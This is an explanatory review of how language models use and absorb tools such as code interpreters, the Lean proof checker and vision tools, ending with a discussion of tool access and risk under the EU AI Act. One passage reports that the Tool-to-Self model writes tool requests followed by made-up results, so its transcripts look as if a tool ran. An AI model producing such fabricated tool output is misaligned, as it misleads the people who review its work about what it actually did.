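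Changes to the loop improved scores. GPT-4o's Travel Planner score rose from 21.1% to 36.1% when the software removed rooms from the model's list once they had failed. GPT-4o-mini's Calendar Scheduling score reached 87.4% when the software prompted it for several candidate times in each round. Such changes make a correct proposal more likely but do not change the guarantee.

The comparison favours the loop, since the direct method gets one attempt and the loop gets up to ten, with a grader checking each one. It fairly shows what a user gains where such a grader exists. But the graders were the benchmarks' own evaluation code, and most people who ask for a travel plan don't have a program that can grade it.

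Gundawar and colleagues say that their system "can never output any fallacious output", but "correct" here means that the output passes the critic's tests. In Meeting Planning, the only critic besides the format check tests whether each meeting is feasible, so it would pass a plan that meets two friends on a day when the traveller could have met five. In Calendar Scheduling, the original evaluation code accepted only one answer per problem, even though some had several valid ones, so the researchers had to rewrite it.

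These results are from 2024, and none of the three models was a reasoning model like o3. Kambhampati and colleagues had argued that a system that spends the same time on every token cannot be doing principled reasoning. That argument is weaker for a model that can write thousands of tokens on a hard problem and a few on an easy one. The group began testing such models that year, when it ran OpenAI's o1 on the planning benchmark it had built. Even if the claim that language models can't plan is out of date for newer models, the argument for the guarantee still holds, because it never depended on how well the model plans.

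### Code interpreters and neurosymbolic AI

The psychologist Gary Marcus makes a broader claim for outside programs. He has argued for decades for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules. In July 2025, he wrote in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2025) that the companies most committed to pure neural networks had proved him right. His main evidence was a graph from the launch of xAI's model Grok 4. It showed that on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test, more computing power brought diminishing returns, while adding tools raised the score sharply.

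He also cites an Apple experiment on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs. Models that had to solve it without code failed at eight rings. Another group then got much better results by having models such as o3 write a program.

Marcus has since extended the claim to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He notes in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that its leaked source code includes a large file of IF-THEN rules, and argues that a system which calls code is "asking symbolic AI to do an important part of the work". His *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* adds a robotics experiment from Tufts University. A system with a symbolic planner solved a three-block version of the Tower of Hanoi 95% of the time, against 34% for the best purely neural system. It solved a four-block version it had not seen before 78% of the time, while the neural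 systems never did. Belle and Marcus make the general case to an academic audience in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, disagrees. He is known for the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods which exploit more computing power tend to beat methods that build in researchers' knowledge. Scientific American quotes him as saying that adding a symbolic, "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". He was speaking about the approach in general, and his objection does not fit a code interpreter well, because nobody has written knowledge of geometry or travel into it and a model can use it for any problem it can turn into a program.

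A better reply is that models can learn how to use the interpreter. Marcus writes that companies are building this capacity in "rather than learning it". Companies do build the interpreter, but in ToRL and ReTool, the two training projects from the previous section, models learned through rewards to make better decisions about when to call it and what program to write. The gains Marcus points to may therefore come as much from training as from the interpreter, and Sutton could also cite them as support for his view.

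Marcus's own reservations matter more for reliability than this dispute does. He writes that the code still comes from a system that depends heavily on similarity to its training examples, and that the code can be badly flawed on unfamiliar problems. The results he cites show that models with tools answer more questions correctly, but not how to tell which answers are still wrong.

### Lean, a checker that fills both roles

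The strongest case for this view comes from formal proof. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program at the core, checks the proofs. New proofs can build on theorems already proved, many of which are in Mathlib, a large shared library.

One of the prompts in Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, asks for a proof of this statement:

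11^5 − 5·11^4 + 10·11^3 − 10·11^2 + 5·11 − 1 = 100000

The question includes the theorem statement, and the model supplies only the proof. Lean is a tool the model can call during its search, sending an unfinished attempt and reading the error message. Lean is also a gate, because the software runs it again when the model has finished and counts the theorem as solved only if the whole proof passes.

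Because Lean checks each proof, researchers can give a model many attempts at a theorem and count it as solved if Lean accepts one of them. Lean can identify the one correct proof among 128 attempts, whereas a user given 127 wrong answers and one right answer to an ordinary exam question wouldn't know which to believe.

Ji and colleagues, at the Chinese company Kuaishou, began with two 7-billion-weight models that could write complete proofs but could not use Lean's error messages while reasoning. They made about 7,000 training examples, many of which contained a failed proof followed by a corrected one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the corrections and Lean checked them. Kambhampati and colleagues said a model would need similar corrections to criticize its own work. Ji and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning, rewarding proofs that Lean accepted and excluding Lean's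 messages from the loss.

On miniF2F, a standard set of formal competition problems, the weaker of the two models went from 67.2% to 70.4% with 128 attempts per problem, and the stronger went from 76.2% to 78.2%. With 32 attempts, reinforcement learning without Lean's feedback raised the weaker model's score from 63.1% to 65.5%, and learning to call Lean raised it to 68.4%. For the stronger model, ordinary reinforcement learning left the score at 75.6%, and learning to call Lean raised it by only a point, to 76.6%. On another set of 325 problems, the stronger model's score fell from 50.8% to 48.7%.

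*Seed-Prover 1.5* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) reports much larger gains from a larger effort. An earlier system, StepFun-Prover, wrote a whole proof and sent it to Lean repeatedly. Seed-Prover 1.5 builds a proof from lemmas, which are smaller results used to prove the main one, and keeps each lemma that Lean accepts. It can also search Mathlib and run Python, with up to 28 calls per attempt. The reward is 1 for a complete proof that Lean verifies and −1 otherwise. During reinforcement learning, its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average number of calls fell from about 15 to 10.

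The trained prover alone solved 359 of 660 formal problems from past years of the Putnam competition, a difficult annual contest for undergraduates. The full system adds a model that writes proofs in ordinary language and another that splits them into lemmas for the prover. This system solved 580, or 87.9%, compared with 56.1% for Google DeepMind's AlphaProof. It also solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 competition within nine hours.

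A month later, *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) reported proofs of all twelve, though the problem Seed-Prover 1.5 had missed took 34 hours. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes this system as Claude Code with an extended set of Lean tools. A general programming agent with no special training as a prover could therefore use Lean well enough to compete with a system ByteDance had trained for the purpose.

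### What Lean does not test

Lean tests whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement matches what its author meant. Small details in the statement can change its meaning.

Lean's functions return a value for every input, so its libraries use agreed defaults, known as junk values, where ordinary mathematics leaves the result undefined. Division by zero gives 0, and so does the square root of a negative number. Subtraction of natural numbers, the whole numbers from zero upwards, also stops at 0, so 2 − 3 is 0. Lean treats the numbers in the sum above as natural numbers unless the author specifies otherwise. The sum happens to come out right, because no running total falls below zero. Written in another order, it goes wrong:

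5·11 − 5·11^4 + 11^5 − 10·11^2 + 10·11^3 − 1

On paper this is still 100,000. In Lean, the first subtraction gives 0 instead of −73,150, and the total is 173,150. The kernel would accept a proof of that total, and the proof would contain no error.

ByteDance Seed had the same difficulty on a larger scale when it tested Seed-Prover 1.5 on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It lists fifteen as solved, but says that in other cases the system proved a trivial or simplified version because the formal statement was faulty. To train the model that splits proofs into lemmas, ByteDance Seed used a language model as a judge and told it to watch for junk values. Lean can't be used to assess whether lemmas are worth proving. Ji and colleagues also used a language model to translate their training problems into Lean, so their training rewards depended on translations that Lean did not check.

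*Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that in systems that check reasoning step by step in Lean, the kernel checks the proofs, but a language model writes the statements and decides which cases they cover. Similarly, many weaker checkers can confirm that a proposed solution works but not that the model found every solution.

The most prominent recent proof raises the same issue. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, together with a version in Lean. Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents took about 88 hours to find the result and 17 more to formalize and verify it in Lean. According to Quanta Magazine, the Lean check gives mathematicians confidence in the result, though the magazine still adds "if the result holds up to further scrutiny". Anyone with the files can run the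 check again, but somebody still has to compare the formal statement with the prize problem, because the kernel can't check that they match.

Outside mathematics, the first obstacle is getting a formal statement to check. *LogicTrack* (2026) notes that most work with external solvers covers tasks that are already close to a formal representation, and that step-by-step checking of general reasoning in ordinary language has been little studied.

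### The step from a callable tool to a gate

A Lean proof counts as a success only if Lean accepts it. A model trained with a code interpreter, as in ToRL or ReTool, has no such check on its answers, because the grader works only when the correct answer is already known and the interpreter runs only the programs the model sends. The training makes correct answers more common, but how common they are has to be measured.

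Kambhampati and colleagues write in their discussion of agents that language models can call outside services, but that this ability doesn't guarantee that a series of calls will reach the goal. Someone who wants their guarantee from a model trained to call tools therefore has to add a sound checker that its output must pass. An agent would need to pass that check before each action it can't undo.

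Language models may make such checkers easier to build. Gundawar and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to write the critics for their scheduling problems, and after small repairs these worked as well as the benchmark's own. They could tell because they already had the benchmark's critics for comparison.

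## The view that the checker is a temporary aid

A gate works only if the checker stays in place for as long as people use the system. Some developers would rather remove the tool after training, when they see it as an expense, and have the model do the tool's work in its weights. *Tool-to-Self* describes its tools as "temporary training scaffolds".

Ordinary training with tools doesn't aim to make the model absorb the checker's work, so any absorption is a side effect. Developers who want absorption have to change the training. Some penalize the model for calling the tool, some gradually switch the tool off, and some rewrite the tool's results as the model's own reasoning.

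### What a call costs

The model has to wait for each call, and it processes the result again on every later turn because the result stays in the text. If ten calls each return 500 tokens, the results total 5,000 tokens, but the model processes 27,500 unless the software stores some of the work between turns. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 attempts at GAIA, a set of long tasks that call for web searches, file reading and some computation. They judged that the models could have dropped or merged 68% of their calls without losing the evidence for the answer.

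Another reason to stop using tools after training is that some outside services charge for every use, as Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning When Not to Act*. A model that needs a tool at run time also passes on the tool's errors. Working without tools can save a lot of time and tokens as well. The finished *Tool-to-Self* model, which answers without tools, is 3.6 times as fast as a model that runs them. In *SpatialCLI*, a model trained to work both ways used about 2,480 tokens per question with tools, including what the tools returned, and 274 without them.

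Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, add that relying on a tool can make a model less accurate. They trained one model to use Python in the ordinary way and another to use it sparingly, then classified their errors on hard competition problems, excluding problems that both models got wrong. In 57.7% of the first model's errors, an unexpected result from Python had misled it. On one number puzzle, it set up the search wrongly, got 0 from three programs in a row and answered 0, when the correct answer was 45.

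For exact computation, keeping the tool can be cheaper than dropping it. ReTool's responses became much shorter once programs replaced written arithmetic, and the untrained model in *SpatialCLI* used 2,738 tokens without tools and 949 with them. Dropping a tool saves money only if the model has learned to do the tool's work in few tokens.

### Charging for calls

Fang and Sun, who work at the travel company Trip.com, started from the ReTool recipe and two models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights. They wanted the models to stop calling Python on easy problems while continuing to call it on hard ones. They first had to decide which problems were easy, and they used the model's own attempts for this. The difficulty of a problem is

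φ = 1 − (correct rollouts / all rollouts)

If 12 of 16 rollouts are right, φ is 0.25. The penalty applies whenever φ is below 0.8, which is a generous definition of easy, since four correct rollouts out of sixteen are enough. It falls only on the correct rollouts, so the model can't gain by giving a quick wrong answer. With a limit of four calls, a correct rollout with N calls loses

λ · sin(π/2 · N/4)

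where λ sets the overall strength. The first call costs 0.38λ, the second adds 0.32λ, and the fourth adds only 0.08λ. The curve is steepest at the start because Fang and Sun want the model to hesitate before its first call.

Subtracting this penalty from the reward causes a problem that they call sign reversal. Suppose four rollouts all get the ten-digit product right, three by hand and one with a single Python call. Without the penalty, the group would produce no update. With it, the rollout that called Python has a slightly lower reward. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation, which is also tiny, so the calling rollout gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get +0.58, however small λ is. Training therefore pushes the model away from a correct answer as hard as it would from the one wrong answer in a group of four.

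Their remedy is to compute two advantages, one from correctness and one from the penalty, and to limit the second:

A = A_correct + 0.9 · clip(A_penalty)

The clip keeps the penalty's advantage within 0.99 times the size of A_correct, plus a margin of 0.0001, and the penalty applies only to correct rollouts. When all the rollouts are right, A_correct is zero, and the penalty can shift the result by no more than 0.00009. When some are wrong, a correct rollout keeps at least about 11% of its credit however many calls it made, and one without calls can get up to 189%. Most of the pressure to avoid Python therefore comes from problems the model solves some of the time. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training collapsed after about 1,100 steps with the unclipped penalty but remained stable with the clip.

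The table compares the 7-billion-weight model after ordinary tool training and after AdaTIR. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and the other three tests are competitions.

| Test | Calls per problem, ordinary → AdaTIR | Accuracy (%), ordinary → AdaTIR |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.83 → 0.02 | 91.0 → 92.8 |
| AMC 2023 | 1.44 → 1.02 | 74.7 → 72.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.02 → 1.45 | 33.8 → 37.1 |
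| AIME 2025 | 2.01 → 1.57 | 27.1 → 27.3 |

On the grade-school problems, the model almost stopped using Python and became slightly more accurate. Many of the calls it gave up were probably unnecessary. In one example, a candle melts by 2 centimetres an hour from 1 p.m. to 5 p.m. The ordinary model worked out the answer, 8 centimetres, in text and then wrote a program to multiply 4 by 2. Penalizing that call removes a habit without requiring any of Python's ability to move into the weights.

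Fang and Sun's better evidence for absorption is a test with Python disabled. On AIME 2024, AdaTIR scored 4.8 points higher than the ordinary tool-trained model, and they conclude that AdaTIR had taken the tool's abilities into its weights. With 30 problems and 16 attempts at each, the lead is about 23 attempts out of 480. The method of disabling Python may also have favoured AdaTIR. The instructions still invited the model to write code, and when it did, the software returned a message that the budget was exceeded and that it should continue by reasoning. A model in the habit of calling Python would use part of its limited space on programs that never ran. The 4.8 points may therefore reflect a weaker habit of calling Python as well as better mathematics. The main comparison also has no model trained in text alone, which would show how much Python had contributed.

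In reducing its Python calls, AdaTIR also skips some that it needs. Among the grade-school problems that only one of the two models got wrong, 91.6% of AdaTIR's errors were cases where it worked by itself and should have used Python, compared with 32.8% for the ordinary model. In one competition problem, two players take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a pile, and the question asks how many starting piles of up to 2,024 tokens let the second player win. AdaTIR worked out the first few cases by hand, made a mistake at three tokens and inferred a false pattern. It could have run a short program that would have returned the correct count, 809.

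### Penalties that stop short of zero

AdaTIR measures difficulty on rollouts in which Python is available. If the model can solve a problem reliably with Python but can't solve it without, AdaTIR will therefore treat the problem as easy and penalize calls that the model needs. Two other groups avoid this by having the model also attempt each problem without tools during training.

Chen, Tang and colleagues, some of them at ByteDance, use a method they call EAPO, in which at least two of the sixteen rollouts in each group run without tools. The reward for a correct answer shrinks with each call beyond the fewest that any correct rollout used, and it shrinks less on hard problems. With their settings, one extra call reduces the reward to 68% of its full value if half the group is right, and to 94% if only a tenth is. Calls fell by 18% on average in their two Qwen models, but the reduction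 in the 7-billion-weight model came from web-style search questions. On mathematics, that model's calls rose from 0.96 to 0.99 per problem. It still called Python about once per GSM8K problem, whereas AdaTIR had almost stopped calling it on that set.

*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for questions that a search engine can help with. Its method, AKBE, keeps the reward unchanged and adds a second training signal. If the model can answer a question without searching, the signal trains it on one of its correct attempts without search. If it succeeds only by searching, the signal trains it on the correct attempt with the fewest searches. If every attempt fails, AKBE adds no signal.

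Their results also show that penalizing calls regardless of whether a question needs them can reduce accuracy. On questions that need several steps, a model with 4 billion weights made 3.16 searches per question after ordinary training and got 45.4% right. OTC-PO, an earlier method that uses this cruder penalty, cut searches to 2.06 per question, but accuracy fell to 41.3%. With AKBE, the model made 2.60 searches and got 46.8% right.

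Ye and colleagues regard a model that never calls a tool as a failure of training. Their 27-billion-parameter model drifted towards that state when they used a conventional reward for efficiency. In CARE-PO, each task has a budget of calls, fixed before training, and a list of the evidence that the answer requires. A correct answer with no calls counts as having gathered no evidence, so it earns only the same reward as a correct answer that used the whole budget. The user chooses low or high effort with a tag in the prompt. The models kept calling tools at both settings.

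Depending on the design, a penalty can leave a model calling Python on one grade-school problem in fifty or on nearly all of them. Neither rate measures how well the model would do with Python switched off, or how it would then compare with a model that never had the tool.

### Withdrawing the tool

*Tool-to-Self* includes that comparison. The researchers further trained a model that reads both images and text, with tools in four runs and without them in another four. The tools could read text in images, turn charts into tables or locate objects. In the runs with tools, the tool gap peaked at 6.4 points after 125 steps and then fell to 3.6 points.

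A shrinking gap could mean that the model was learning to do without its tools, or that it was getting worse at using them. The paper reports that the tool-trained version's score rose to 0.76 and then declined, so the gap alone doesn't establish absorption. The researchers therefore also looked at the questions that the original model got wrong by itself but right when it could read the tool's output. They calculated the share of these that the tool-trained version could answer without tools and the version trained without tools could not, and called it the internalization rate.

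The result depended on whether the image the model received still contained the information in the tool's answer. Software shrinks a photograph and divides it into patches before a model of this kind processes it, so a house number that is legible in the original may be a smudge in the model's version. A text reader can read the number from the original photograph, but no amount of training will let the model recover digits that the shrinking removed. To separate the two cases, the researchers ran each tool on the shrunken image. If the tool's output still led the model to the right answer, they called the question computation-bound, because the model had the information and lacked only the processing. Otherwise they called it information-bound.

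The internalization rate reached about 0.19 on computation-bound questions and later fell to 0.14. On information-bound questions it stayed near 0.02, a level the researchers regard as noise. When they gave the model a sharper version of the image, many information-bound questions became computation-bound, and the model internalized almost as much on these as on other computation-bound questions.

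*Tool-to-Self* deliberately tries to produce absorption. Its method keeps only computation-bound questions and begins with worked examples in which a tool's output corrects the model's mistake. It masks the tool's output in the main loss, as ordinary tool training does, but adds a term with a weight of 0.1 that trains the model to write the output itself.

During the reinforcement learning that follows, the software shows the model the results of fewer and fewer of its calls. The probability that the model sees a result starts at 1 and falls steadily to 0 over the first 500 of 600 steps. When the software withholds a result, the model has to write its own prediction of what the tool would have returned and continue from there. The software still runs the real tool and uses the hidden result in two ways.

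The first rewards the model for inventing output that resembles the real output. Software scores the similarity and adds half of that score to the reward for a correct answer. The second is self-distillation. The model processes the same text twice, once with the real tool results and once without them. Training then moves its next-token probabilities without the results towards those with them, but only when the version with the real results reaches the right answer.

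By the end of training, the invented outputs had an average similarity of 0.783 to the real ones, and the internalization rate on computation-bound questions was 0.42. The researchers also tried changing parts of the method:

| Version of the method | Internalization rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.42 |
| Tool switched off abruptly at step 250 | 0.27 |
| No training on returned text in the worked examples | 0.18 |
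| No matching reward and no self-distillation | 0.16 |
| A charge for each call in place of gradual withdrawal | 0.13 |

The last row is relevant to AdaTIR and similar methods, which penalize tool calls. In that row, a penalty on calls produced no more absorption than ordinary tool training had by its end. The penalty was simpler than AdaTIR's and the tools were different, so this doesn't refute Fang and Sun, but it supports the suspicion that a penalty mainly changes when a model calls a tool.

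Across thirteen sets of questions about images, the finished model did as well as or better than most models that still use tools. The tool users did better where fine detail matters. The best of them scored 88.2 against the finished model's 81.2 on a test of reading text in images, and 88.2 against 85.2 on a test of finding small details in large photographs. The finished model also still writes tool requests and follows each with a made-up result, so someone reading the transcript could easily conclude that a tool had run.

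### Rewriting results as reasoning

*SpatialCLI* handles absorption differently, keeping the tools available throughout reinforcement learning and doing the transfer afterwards. It gives a model four tools, which locate objects, trace their outlines, and estimate their distance and orientation. To find the farthest of several teddy bears in a photograph, the model can request the outline of each bear, then the distance to each, and compare the distances.

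Once the model uses the tools well, software collects its successful attempts, and a language model rewrites them as ordinary reasoning. It first turns the result of each call into a statement about the picture. It doesn't have the correct answer at this point, so it can't invent evidence to fit. A second pass, which has the answer, joins the statements into a short argument without adding new facts. The tool-using model then trains on two versions of each attempt. In one, it has to write the argument and the answer without tools, so it learns to produce facts that came from a tool. The other keeps the original calls and applies an ordinary loss mask to the results, so the model reads them but isn't trained to produce them.

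On MindCube, a test of spatial reasoning, the original model with 8 billion weights scored 29.3%. After training it scored 84.6% with tools and 73.8% without them, so it kept about four fifths of the gain without tools. On a test that the researchers built themselves, the score rose from 35.3% to 91.3% with tools and 72.7% without. That test probably favours the tools, because the researchers used specialist vision programs to choose the questions and dropped any where the programs' evidence was missing or inconsistent.

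On the researchers' own test, they also compared different kinds of training material:

| Material for the final stage | Score without tools (%) | Score with tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 35.3 | 66.5 |
| Final answers only | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| Tool-use version only | 42.2 | 89.0 |
| Rewritten version only | 71.1 | 62.6 |
| Both versions | 72.7 | 91.3 |

Training on tool use alone taught the model to use tools but raised its score without them by only seven points. Training on the rewritten version alone improved its performance without tools but left it worse with them than it had been originally. After training on both versions, the model did well with or without tools, so a model can learn to work without a tool and still remember how to use it.

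The transfer was incomplete even with both. The model's average score for reproducing the four tools' outputs by itself rose from 45.6 to 61.6 during the final stage. Without tools, models with 27 and 35 billion weights scored 76.3% and 75.0%, a few points more than the 8-billion-weight model, but all three scored between 91% and 92% with tools. The remaining gap varied by task. On one test of relative camera positions, the 8-billion-weight model scored 53.8% with tools and 32.3% without. On a test of object orientation, it did slightly better without them.

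### From perception tools to exact checkers

The strongest results for deliberately training a model to absorb a tool come from tools that are themselves neural networks. These tools read text, outline objects and estimate distances, and they make mistakes. A model that learns to imitate one replaces one set of learned weights with another, so no guarantee of correctness is lost, as it would be with a calculator.

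A reward for partial matches suits outlining an object better than multiplying numbers. Suppose a developer used *Tool-to-Self* to teach a model to multiply two ten-digit numbers. The software would withhold the calculator's result, and the model might write 38,940,571,602,629,673,015. If eighteen of the twenty digits were correct, a reward based on similarity would be 90% of the maximum. An outline that covers 90% of a teddy bear is good enough for most purposes, but a product with two wrong digits is wrong. If the developer rewarded only exact matches, a model that never got all twenty digits right would learn nothing from the reward.

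Exact checkers are good candidates for absorption in one respect, because a multiplication question or a formal proof contains all the information needed to get the result. Calculators and proof checkers are computation-bound in the terms of *Tool-to-Self*, while search engines are often information-bound, since no training will put tomorrow's news into the weights. This fits AdaTIR's results with a search tool, where calls fell only from 1.00 to 0.95 per question, although Fang and Sun attribute this partly to the short training. To absorb a checker, however, the network must also be able to carry out the computation.

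AdaTIR is the main evidence for this view from work with an exact tool, and it covers only models of at most 7 billion weights. Its clearest result is on grade-school arithmetic, which models of that size could often do already. On competition problems, the model still called Python more than once per problem. This is good evidence that a model can learn to drop unnecessary calls, but weak evidence that it can learn to replace a calculator.

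A developer can keep the checker and still get much of the speed gained by not calling it repeatedly. A model that multiplies without a calculator is faster than one that stops several times to call one, and requiring the answer to pass a check at the end adds only one more run, provided that the software can identify which product to check.

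## The view that inside or outside makes no difference to risk

A model with a calculator and a model that has absorbed multiplication can produce the same twenty digits. Someone worried about what an AI agent might do with the product has little reason to care which part computed it. The third view generalizes from this and holds that the checker's place has no bearing on how dangerous a system is. The argument for it runs as follows:

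1. Training with tools rewards whole rollouts. When an answer is right, every token the model wrote gets credit, including its calls.
2. The weights therefore adapt to the tools. The model learns when to call, what to ask and how to use the reply, so training shapes the model and its tools as one agent.
3. What this agent can do is what the model and its tools can do together.
4. The harm an agent could cause depends on what it can do, wherever in the agent the work takes place.
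5. If the model lacks an ability and a tool supplies it, the lack therefore gives no reassurance.

This view is an argument against the claim that language models make poor agents because they need outside planners, simulators and verifiers. A model that has already learned to use such programs lacks only the programs themselves, and many of them are free to download.

The account of training is accurate for ToRL and ReTool, though training changes only the model. A calculator is the same program before and after, so "one agent" here means a model that has adapted to a fixed tool. The tool gap roughly measures how much the model has come to depend on that tool.

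Researchers who study agents often make the point about joint ability. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an ability that a model lacks on its own may appear once the model runs inside a larger system. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of such systems, states that many of the largest gains in reliability come without changing the underlying model.

### Gwern's case for agents

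Some of the support for this view comes from an older debate that used "tool" in a different sense. In that debate, a "Tool AI" only gives answers, much as Google Maps suggests a route and leaves the driving to a person, while an "Agent AI" acts by itself. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* responded to a proposal to make AI safe by limiting it to advice.

Gwern gives two reasons to expect people to prefer agents. One is speed. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the rest can at most double the program's speed. The other is intelligence, because an AI that learns to choose actions can also learn to choose how it computes, including which data to study, how long to work on a problem, and when to use a memory or an outside program. Gwern also proves that an agent can always do at least as well as a Tool AI if it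 has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help, because an agent that takes no actions is a Tool AI. Lin and Xu's proof about models with tools uses the same step.

The passage closest to the one-agent argument is Gwern's claim that there is "no hard Cartesian boundary between an algorithm & its environment". Gwern describes many layers between an algorithm's core and the furthest part of its environment, and argues that the more of them the algorithm can model and control, the more it can do. A code interpreter would be one of the nearest layers, so training a model to use it lets the model do more, as training it to use its own memory would.

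Most of Gwern's examples date from 2015 to 2019, before language models learned to call tools. Gwern is also writing about which kind of AI will win in competition, and doesn't claim that an ability is equally dangerous inside and outside the weights. The essay is useful here mainly because it supports a premise that the numbered steps leave out, that somebody will connect the missing tool. A model's need for planners and simulators would be reassuring if developers reliably withheld them, but Gwern's economic argument is a reason to doubt that they will.

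### The parity principle

The other source, *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998), is a philosophical paper about where a person's mind stops and the rest of the world begins. It compares three ways to judge whether a shape on a screen fits a gap, as in the computer game Tetris. A person can turn the shape in her head, press a button that turns it on the screen, or, in some imagined future, use a brain implant that turns it as fast as the computer does. Most people would count the implant's work as part of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently, since it does the same computation outside the skull. Tetris players already often use the button to find out whether a shape fits. Turning the shape this way takes about 300 milliseconds, compared with about 1,000 in the head.

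The general rule is now known as the parity principle. If a part of the world does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking. Long multiplication with pen and paper is one example.

They then extend the principle to beliefs. Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, finds the same address in a notebook he always carries. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up.

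Clark and Chalmers do not count every aid as part of the mind. They think three features of Otto's use of his notebook play a crucial role: he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information in it, and he accepts that information automatically when he finds it. They are less sure whether he must also have consciously accepted the information at some earlier time.

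### Applying parity to a tool call

How well a tool call meets these conditions depends on the model's training. ReTool's model wrote code in nearly all its responses, so it used the interpreter about as constantly as Otto used his notebook. After AdaTIR, a model almost stopped calling Python on grade-school problems, and someone who opened a notebook that rarely would hardly be relying on it. *The Library Theorem* (2026) applies parity to a model with an indexed store of files and attaches the same condition. If the model ignores the store because it "already knows" the answer, the two don't form an extended thinker, and the model has only what its weights contain. Whether the model and its tool count as one agent therefore depends partly on habits that training can change.

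*Memory in the Loop* (2026) proposes speed as the test of easy access. A memory store that runs inside the agent's own process answers in about 100 microseconds, while one across a network takes about 110 milliseconds, roughly 1,100 times as long. The paper treats the fast store as a candidate for the agent's own memory and the slow one as an external tool. By this standard, a calculator might be part of the agent while it runs on the same computer, but not after the developer moves it to a remote server. Clark and Chalmers are less strict. They imagine Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain, and still say that she believes whatever she can retrieve without a struggle.

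Automatic acceptance is the most awkward condition. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which is about people who use language models, identifies it as the main way human-AI teams fail. It concludes that a person who uses a model well consults it rather than extending her mind with it. Models that use Python face a similar problem, since unexpected results from Python often misled Fang and Sun's ordinary tool-trained model. A model that stopped to question a suspicious result would be more reliable but, under this condition, less fully joined to its interpreter.

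Many philosophers reject the parity principle altogether. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse its supporters of the coupling-constitution fallacy, the mistake of concluding that an object is part of someone's thinking just because it is connected to them. Their joking example is a pencil that thinks 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. They also hold that thinking requires states that have meaning in their own right. A calculator would fail this requirement even if the model called it on every problem, because the digits on its display have meaning only by human agreement. Clark answered them in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, and in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, Piredda (2017) also defends the extended mind against both criticisms.

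*There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* raises a different problem, which is that a rival parity principle favouring the inside is equally available, and choosing between the two means deciding beforehand whether the mind extends. For a tool call, someone might argue that a multiplication routine in the weights is only a calculator in an unusual place, so it doesn't reason any more than a desk calculator does.

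These objections are about what counts as thinking, and the argument about risk doesn't depend on that. If an agent's plan requires it to multiply two numbers correctly, the plan works equally well whether or not the calculator's work counts as thinking. A reader can side with Adams and Aizawa and still agree that an assessor should count everything the model and its tools can do together.

The more serious difficulty for the risk argument is that an assessor of risk needs to know how easily somebody could remove a part, and who could do it. Otto's notebook seems easier to take away than Inga's memory, but Clark and Chalmers regard this difference as shallow. They reply that a surgeon might tamper with Inga's brain, and that the mere possibility of interference doesn't deprive her of the belief. That may be right about belief, but risk also depends on who controls the part. In another of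 their examples, an engineer carries a slide rule on his belt and decides when to use it, whereas a model's calculator usually runs in a sandbox that other people operate.

### How regulators and evaluators count tools

The European Union's AI Act already treats tools as a factor in which models need the closest oversight. It places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", roughly meaning that the models' capabilities or reach could cause harm across society. Under *Article 51*, high-impact capabilities are a main criterion for placing a model in this group.

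The EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than a set amount of computation. That total includes fine-tuning before release, but attaching a tool afterwards adds nothing to it. The European Commission can also designate a model individually. *Recital 111*, in the Act's preamble, lists some of the criteria, including the number of users, the model's autonomy and "the tools it has access to". In its published answers about AI agents, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive", citing point (e) of Annex XIII, where the Act sets out the criteria. The Commission's earlier *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes that models behind the state of the art may still pose systemic risks through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it such things as tools,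 memory and further attempts.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns the Act's duties into procedures that companies can adopt to demonstrate compliance. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. It treats versions of a model with different tools as versions of the same model, and systemic risk assessments have to cover the most advanced and the most widely used versions. Companies that sign the Code agree to test a model with tool access equivalent to what they expect in use, and to match the skill of the people who might misuse it. Both commitments are part of elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do.

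The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares this requirement with what eight AI companies disclose about their own tests. The disclosures include flexible token limits in tests of hacking ability and scores based on five attempts per question in tests on chemical and biological weapons. Independent evaluators also test models with tools attached. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, runs models in software that lets them execute commands on a computer. The UK AI Security Institute publishes a testing program, Inspect, that comes with tools for running code.

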